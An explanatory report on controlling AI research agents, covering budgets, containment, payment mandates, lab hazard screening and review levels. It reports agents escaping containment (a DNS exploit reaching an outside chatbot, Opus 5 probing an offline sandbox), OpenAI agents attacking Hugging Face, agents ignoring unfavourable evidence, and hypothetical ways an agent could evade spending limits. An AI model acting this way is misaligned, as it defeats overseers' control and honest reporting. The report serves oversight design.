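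The simplest limit is on the number of experiments, as in the benchmark by Wen and Liu. Requests that the benchmark's laboratory service rejects do not count against the budget. When several limits apply, a request must satisfy all of them. If a reaction needs $30 of reagents and two hours on an instrument, a laboratory service should reserve both or neither. Otherwise the agent could use up the reagents and then find that it cannot measure the product.

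Network limits can stop actions that cost no money. In one RSIGym run without internet access, Opus 5 tried to direct a test to an address in its own workspace, where it could have recorded the incoming requests. The workspace's rules on incoming and outgoing connections blocked the attempt.

#### Expiry and transfers

A budget also needs an end date. If the catalyst search ends in June with $900 unspent, an agent still holding the key could spend the money in October on something else. Near the end date, the service should refuse any job that could run past it, or ask the group for an extension. Keys can expire much sooner. If the agent has to renew its key every hour, the group can cut off access by refusing the next renewal, even if it doesn't know where every copy is.

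An end date achieves little if the agent can move money out of the budget before then. On the last day, it could buy $900 of prepaid cloud credit. The ledger would show an ordinary computing purchase under the ceiling, but the agent could still use the credit the following year. The group should therefore prohibit prepaid credit, gift cards and transfers to other accounts, and require suppliers to refund the account that paid.

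Agents can also trade work. An agent with spare GPU-hours can run simulations for an agent that has none. Tying the key to one machine keeps the second agent from using it, but doesn't stop the first from accepting the work. The service would have to detect that the simulations belong to another project, which again requires checking what the GPU-hours are used for, and that is difficult.

### One total for every copy

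An agent can start copies of itself or delegate work to other agents, known as sub-agents. Separate budgets then fail to limit total spending, even if every agent obeys its own limit. Suppose each agent can spend $100. If one agent starts ten others and each of those starts ten more, the 111 agents can spend $11,100 in total. If each of the newest 100 agents also starts ten, the total rises to 1,111 agents and $111,100.

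Companies already use large numbers of agents. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI has described using 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent had a $100 limit, together they could spend $1 million.

The service can enforce a limit on a whole campaign by charging every copy and sub-agent to one balance. Splitting $5,000 into 50 fixed shares of $100 would leave some copies with unspent money while others ran out. A more flexible arrangement lets each of the 50 copies spend up to $200 and the whole campaign up to $5,000. The $200 limit keeps one faulty copy from using the whole budget. The individual limits add up to $10,000, but the campaign can't spend more than $5,000 because the service also enforces the shared total.

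Other limits need shared totals as well. A limit of eight hours per agent would allow 50 copies to do 400 agent-hours of work in a night. The service must also recognise which agents belong to the campaign. Only the principal should be able to register a new campaign, because otherwise an agent could give itself a new budget whenever the old one ran out.

A shared total makes every agent depend on one service. If that service breaks down, the group must choose between stopping all new work and letting agents continue without a limit. For an overnight campaign that nobody is watching, stopping is safer.

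### Stopping work that has already started

OpenAI also mainly limits what its most advanced models can reach, rather than what they spend. It set out these safety measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring.

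OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a change it announced in October, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a barrier cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through this containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job and calls security staff. A model must also pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the containment, and another before public release.

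OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that stops jobs, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The software caches recent permissions, so the stop can take up to 35 seconds. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs, because the check happens where the model runs. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it.

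The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but the job took two and a half hours to stop. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent layers.

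OpenAI's rules called for a faster response to the most serious alerts. The company expected staff to pause a job if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). An automatic stop removes that wait, but only when the monitor detects the problem.

At the $22 per agent-hour of Anthropic's April study, 10,000 agents would cost about $61 a second, so a 35-second delay would cost about $2,100 and a delay of two and a half hours $550,000. Other work may also continue after the model's output stops. A robot could continue a program the agent had already sent it, and a supplier could still ship an order, so the catalyst group would need its laboratory and purchasing accounts to respond to the same stop instruction.

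OpenAI's measures don't establish that its containment is secure. Repeated attacks by its own models can reveal flaws, but if the attacks fail, that shows only that those models found no way out. The offline rule also applies only to research. Once employees use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A contained model may also still waste its computing time or use it for the wrong purpose.

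OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe, as something the company is working towards. It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In August, OpenAI also estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing as the model use it monitored, so a group that spent $1,000 on running its agent might need another $200 to monitor it in the same way.

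### Buying from outside suppliers

The group's service can control its computers and instruments, but the ruthenium compound has to come from a supplier. If the agent has the university's card number, it can buy from any seller that accepts the card. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) points out that card payments are designed for a buyer who is the cardholder or somebody holding the card. They do not provide for software that buys on instructions while the cardholder is absent.

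Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one of several attempts to provide for purchases by AI agents. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the agent may buy. If the agent changed a limit of $300 to $3,000, the signature would no longer match the record, which would reveal the tampering.

For the ruthenium compound, the process would work roughly like this.

1. The agent works out what the group wants and drafts the mandates. They might specify one gram of the compound, a price of up to $300, a preferred supplier and the right to a refund.
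2. The agent submits them for signature through what AP2 calls a trusted surface. This interface has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent could sign for itself.
3. The agent gives the supplier a signed Checkout Mandate, which AP2 intends as proof that it has authority to make the purchase.
4. A signed Payment Mandate authorises the payment, and the agent completes the order.

An earlier version of AP2 used different mandates. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that an Intent Mandate recorded the user's instructions and a Cart Mandate confirmed a particular purchase. The user could approve that purchase directly, or the agent could make it under the recorded instructions. The group leader could therefore sign for one bottle or authorize the agent beforehand to spend.

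According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, the protocol also limits what each participant sees. The agent never sees the full card number, so it cannot use the number elsewhere. The company that holds the payment details doesn't see the user's written instructions to the agent.

A signed mandate does not track how much has already been spent under it. If the agent showed the same $300 mandate to ten suppliers, each would find a valid signature, and together they could charge $3,000. The ten simultaneous jobs had the same problem. Whoever releases the payments must keep a running total and reserve the money for each order, so a mandate works best alongside a balance that the principal's service or payment company holds.

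#### Who is liable?

AP2 acknowledges that existing payment systems assign liability on the assumption that a person takes part directly. Its mandates provide evidence in a dispute, but a technical protocol cannot decide who is legally responsible. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the first question is whether the agent acted within the authority the user had given it, which may be express or implied, as when an instruction leaves the agent some discretion.

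If the agent buys the right compound for $240, the purchase is within the signed $300 limit, so the university authorised it and would normally have to pay, even if the compound turns out to be a poor catalyst. If the agent agrees to pay $900, the limit is good evidence that the university did not authorise the purchase. A supplier that saw the limit and accepted the order anyway would have a weak claim for payment. The loss could still fall on the supplier, the payment company, the agent's developer or the university, depending on their contracts and the applicable law.

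The hardest case is probably an order that is within the price limit but for the wrong compound. If the group leader approved that particular order, the university will struggle to blame anyone else. If the agent chose it under a general instruction, the wording of that instruction matters much more. Agentic Payment Research reports that an earlier AP2 specification included a table of examples distinguishing mistaken purchases the user had approved from those the user had not. The table was illustrative, and a court would not have to follow it.

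PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* also describes liability as unclear when software starts a payment, and notes that Regulation E, a US rule on electronic transfers, was not designed for software payers. Regulation E protects consumers, so a university buying reagents would ordinarily have to rely on its contracts anyway. The university could agree with its regular suppliers in advance that an order outside a signed mandate does not bind it, and that they will take back unopened chemicals if the agent orders the wrong ones.

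## What must people review that a spending limit does not catch?

The price of an experiment is a poor guide to its danger. Bleach and an acidic cleaner cost a few dollars, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. By contrast, GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures to make a harmless fluorescent protein.

Suppose a $20 reaction in the catalyst search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire that would do $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $500, or 25 times the price of the reaction. A $400 batch of simulations costs 20 times as much as the reaction and adds almost no danger. An agent with a $5,000 budget could run the reaction 250 times without overspending, and the chance of at least one fire would be about 22% (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰).

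The danger of a step also depends on what is already in the flask. A strong oxidant is an ordinary reagent, but it can turn some ruthenium compounds into ruthenium tetroxide, which is toxic and evaporates easily. The robot receives the same command to add oxidant whether or not the flask contains such a compound. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024), by Xiangru Tang and colleagues, makes the general point that the same action can have very different consequences in different contexts. Tang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to judge an agent's actions and decisions as well as the accuracy of its output, and they prioritize controlling risk over increasing autonomy.

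### AutoDNA

AutoDNA is a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan experiments and robots carry them out. Its builders described it in *Nature* in November 2026. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that in earlier automated laboratories, experts usually configured the instruments and fixed the procedure in advance. AutoDNA starts from a request in everyday language. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early account, describes what happens after the request.

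1. A planning agent drafts possible procedures, with help from an agent that searches the scientific literature.
2. An agent that manages the reagents reports what is in stock, and the planner drops any procedure the laboratory cannot supply.
3. A programming agent turns the procedure into code for the instruments.
4. Another agent schedules the work, runs it and checks the results.
5. If the results are poor, a further agent suggests why, and the planner revises the procedure.

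The published AutoDNA system coordinates more than 20 types of instrument. In its longest demonstration, it used DNA to store a sentence attributed to Stephen Hawking. 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that AutoDNA made and sequenced 78 strands, which took 11,382 hardware operations over about 203.5 hours, and recovered the text exactly. AutoDNA also improved a method of building DNA one unit at a time until each step succeeded 97.8% of the time on average, about the same rate as human experts had achieved. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) adds that AutoDNA identified a cancer mutation that clinical testing had also found.

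During the eight-day storage run, people still replaced buffer solutions and tubes and added 108 pipette tips, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026). They had also built and configured the laboratory and prepared the reagents. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that they dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. But most of these jobs, such as refilling a buffer bottle, do not require anyone to consider what an experiment is for or whether it is dangerous.

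Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who had roughly this worry: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps at which a person must authorise the work and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress. Chen's answer suggests that the published system did not yet have all of this.

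The demonstrations were not alarming, since they involved only DNA and RNA, without cells or animals, and Turner notes that the paper does not establish that a novice could use AutoDNA for dangerous work. The concern is what such laboratories could lead to. The bioengineer Drew Endy told NPR that biology has traditionally been hard to control, which has given some protection against misuse. He thinks rules to reduce the risks are achievable, but that governments need to make them a priority well before a disaster (Riddle, 2026).

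#### Accidents and misuse

AutoDNA does have safety checks. Before it runs new code on real instruments, it tests the code in a simulation that tracks the volume of each liquid and the position of each container. 网易科技 reports that in one experiment, the simulation caught an instruction to measure a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier test in which the programming agent detected that its own code had left out a transfer, which would have caused the machines to heat and measure empty wells.

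Such checks save samples and equipment, but they don't stop a harmful experiment whose code is correct, and may even make it more likely to work. Similarly, the agent that manages the reagents can check that a chemical is in stock without checking whether this user should have it. In a commentary published with the paper, James Zou of Stanford University wrote that operational safety is not the same as biosecurity, and that laboratories should screen proposed experiments before running them.

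Screening cannot replace the simulation either. A biologist who approves a harmless experiment has not checked whether the centrifuge is balanced.

### Screening an order

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how a scientist anywhere in the world can submit an experiment to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, receive a cost estimate and decide whether to go ahead. A natural time for the laboratory to screen the experiment for hazards is while the scientist is considering the price.

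| Check | Evidence | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A verified institution and a named person who approved this order | An order from an agent that is misusing a genuine customer's key |
| Materials | Lists of controlled chemicals and organisms; a comparison of ordered DNA with known dangerous sequences | Safe ingredients that become dangerous together |
| Purpose | A written plan that a specialist compares with the order | A false plan that is plausible |

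An agent weakens the customer check. If it orders through the university's account, the laboratory will find a real university with a good record, and may never learn whether anyone there knows about the order. The approval should therefore come from a person, through a route the agent cannot use. Turner recommends keeping records of who authorised each experiment. He also wants evaluators to test the whole system with agents that can take actions, to see whether the screening would flag a prohibited experiment before it runs.

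#### Do the rules cover agents?

The clearest official rules concern synthetic DNA and RNA. A 2024 US government framework asks sellers to check orders for "sequences of concern", such as those that make a pathogen dangerous. Sellers should also report suspicious orders, keep records and verify that customers who order such sequences have a legitimate use for them. The framework expects federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that follow it. A presidential order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework, so a laboratory has to check which version applies when it buys.

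An agent's DNA order gets the same sequence check as a person's, because the check depends on the DNA. But the 2024 framework treats the customer as a person or an organisation and has no separate procedure for software that orders for them. A company could follow the framework fully and still not know that an agent had chosen the sequence.

Cloud laboratories are less well covered. The 2024 framework applies to sellers of DNA and RNA and to makers of benchtop machines that produce them, but it sets no general rules for laboratories that run other people's experiments. When a cloud laboratory buys DNA, the seller will usually screen the order. A laboratory that makes its own, as AutoDNA does, may never place such an order, so it needs to screen requests itself. Laws on dangerous pathogens and controlled chemicals still apply to the laboratory, but they cover only the materials they name.

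### Reviewing a request for more

A spending limit stops the catalyst agent at $5,000, but it doesn't help the group decide whether to raise the limit. The group bases that decision on results, most of which the agent has produced, selected and described.

Suppose the group's current catalyst gives a 74% yield. The agent has tested 40 new mixtures once each and asks for another $3,000 because one of them reached 91%. One mixture did test at 91%, but the agent leaves out the other 39 results and the measurement error's standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

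If none of the 40 mixtures were better than the present catalyst, random error would still make some look better. For normally distributed errors, the highest of 40 measurements is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the true value. The group should therefore expect a best result of about 91% (74 + 2.16 × 8) from 40 mixtures that offer no improvement.

The group leader could discover this from the original measurements if the instrument sends them directly to the ledger. A chemist could then repeat the best mixture four times for perhaps $200. The average of four measurements has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the true yield is 74%, the average has less than a 2% chance of exceeding 82.5%, which is halfway between the two figures. The leader can approve the $200 now and decide about the $3,000 afterwards.

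#### Records of an agent's reasoning

An agent may leave out unfavourable evidence without intending to mislead. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) cites a large analysis of agents' records, in which agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only about a quarter of cases.

Takahara and Mizoguchi built a system that makes such lapses easier to see. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. It can add log entries but not erase them. It can declare a hypothesis supported at a probability of 0.8 or more and refuted at 0.2 or less. In one run on the crystal structures of metal oxides and similar compounds, the agent registered 16 hypotheses and settled or shelved all of them, and a reviewer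 could read what happened to the failed hypotheses as well as the successful one.

The agent still chooses the probabilities, though. In the three research tasks, no hypothesis to which it initially gave a probability above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been confident only when it had good reason, or may have tested its favourite ideas too gently. A reviewer can't tell which from the log, however tidy it is, and so also needs evidence from outside the agent's control.

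*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes one way to check results independently in computational research. The agent trying to improve a scientific model never sees the final test data. A separate evaluation agent calculates the score with standard code, and an auditing agent searches the record for attempts to game the test. The researchers had compared the auditing agent's judgements with people's. In a laboratory, the equivalent is having someone else prepare and measure the sample again.

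Outside scrutiny has already mattered in this field. The A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots and AI make new materials, reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had produced dozens of them within days. Scientific American recounts that other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the journal later published a correction. A funder who relied only on the first version would have had too favourable a view of the results.

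#### Keeping refusal affordable

A reviewer also has to be able to refuse a request for more money without losing much. If the agent starts a three-week stability test with one week's money left, the group must pay for the rest or throw away the first week's work. This puts the leader under pressure to approve even a weak request. The group can avoid this by letting the agent start only experiments that its current grant can cover to the end, and by reserving enough money to shut them down safely.

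### Closing a grant

Besides any unspent money, a campaign usually leaves things behind, some of which would let an agent keep working.

| What remains | What could go wrong | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and chemicals | Another agent uses them for work nobody has approved | Lists them, assigns them to an approved project or a store, and disposes of waste |
| Keys, passwords and supplier accounts | The agent, or a copy of it, keeps its access | Cancels them at the service and confirms that an old key no longer works |
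| Data | Confidential data ends up in another project | Archives the results and deletes data it had permission to use only for this campaign |
| Trained models | Somebody uses a model for a purpose the data's owners did not allow | Records what data trained it and decides who may run it |
| Unused credit | The agent spends it after the campaign ends | Returns it to the account that paid |

When closing a grant, the group should first stop new orders, including subscriptions and scheduled jobs that would restart by themselves. A chemist then takes charge of any reaction still in progress, because cutting off the agent's access could leave a heated flask with nobody controlling it. Once the reactions are safe, the group cancels the agent's keys and waits for the last bills. It then compares the ledger with the suppliers' invoices and the instruments' logs, and a named person signs to confirm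 that the grant is closed.

An agent's working methods can also outlast the project. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes agent skills, which are instructions for doing a task, often kept in simple text files. Scientists can easily share and accumulate them. A skill file from the catalyst search could save the next agent weeks of trial and error, but it could also contain a password or describe a way around a limit. Someone should read these files before another agent uses them.

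Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI research agents should not count as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The scientists who use them have to oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the results. These questions may come years later, and the scientists can answer them only if the group keeps the original data and the ledger after taking away the agent's access.

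### Levels of review for the catalyst search

In the catalyst search, the group could match the review to the hazard and to how unfamiliar the work is.

| Level | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | Measuring an approved mixture under approved conditions | The agent; a chemist checks a random sample afterwards |
| 2. New combination | Approved chemicals that the group has never mixed | The chemist on duty, before the robot starts |
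| 3. New material or more money | A compound with no serious known hazard, or a request for $3,000 | The group leader, after seeing the original data |
| 4. New hazard | A material or reaction that could release a toxic gas or explode | The group leader and the university's safety officer, before anyone buys anything; either can refuse |
| 5. Different kind of work | Any experiment with living organisms | Nobody within this campaign; it needs a new project and a specialist committee |

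The $240 ruthenium compound might belong at level 3. If the agent plans to combine it with a strong oxidant, the order moves to level 4, even though the price is the same.

The agent should not assign the levels, since it could describe a new hazard as routine, by mistake or deliberately. Software can compare each order with a list of chemicals, combinations and conditions that the group's chemists have approved, and send any order that does not match to a person.

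#### The reviewers' time

Suppose the agent places 200 orders in a week: 180 at level 1, 15 at level 2, four at level 3 and one at level 4. A chemist spends five minutes on each of ten randomly chosen routine orders and on each new combination. A level 3 review takes 30 minutes and a level 4 review two hours. The total is 365 minutes, or about six hours. Spending 15 minutes on every order would take 50 hours, more than one person's working week.

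*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of over 600 scientists. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output. A single reviewer who did all six hours of review would use up most of a typical week's saving, so the group should count review time among the resources the campaign uses.

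Random checks can expose a common fault in the list, but they are poor protection against a single dangerous order. If 18 of the 180 routine orders belonged at a higher level, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 66% of the time. If only one did, the sample would include it less than 6% of the time. To guard against a single dangerous order, the group needs physical limits, such as keeping the most hazardous chemicals in a locked cabinet that the robot cannot reach.

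#### What scientists want to check

The Allen Institute for AI interviewed 17 scientists about what they would need before trusting agents with their own studies, and published the results in November 2026 in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. The answers fell under five headings: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. As well as checking an agent's final answer, the scientists wanted to know what information it had used, which sources it had left out and whether it had followed the requested method.

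This exposes a gap in the levels above, which sort orders by physical hazard. An agent that reads only the papers supporting its favoured catalyst could stay at level 1 for months. The group leader should look for contrary evidence at every level 3 review, and perhaps once a month if the agent makes no requests. The list should also cover files, so that a person reviews any request to open a confidential dataset, even though opening it costs nothing and cannot hurt anyone in the laboratory.

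The interviews do not show where most scientists would draw the lines. The participants were US researchers from Ai2's existing network, and Ai2 describes the study as exploratory, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026). The participants also disagreed about boundaries. One biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods. A political scientist worried that restrictions on what AI can discuss might obstruct research on political violence. Level 4 carries a similar risk. If the safety officer refuses everything unfamiliar, the group loses good experiments, so a refusal should come with reasons and a chance to propose a safer version.

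*Risks of AI Scientists* recommends putting risk control ahead of autonomy, which makes good sense for a new toxic material. Doing the same for the 180 routine orders could weaken risk control by using up the attention reviewers need for the one hazardous order.

The levels also depend on having chemists who can tell when a new mixture is dangerous, and people learn this partly by doing routine work. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills to teach future students. The catalyst group could leave some of its level 1 measurements to trainees. This would slow the group a little, but it would train future reviewers and produce a set of results without the agent.
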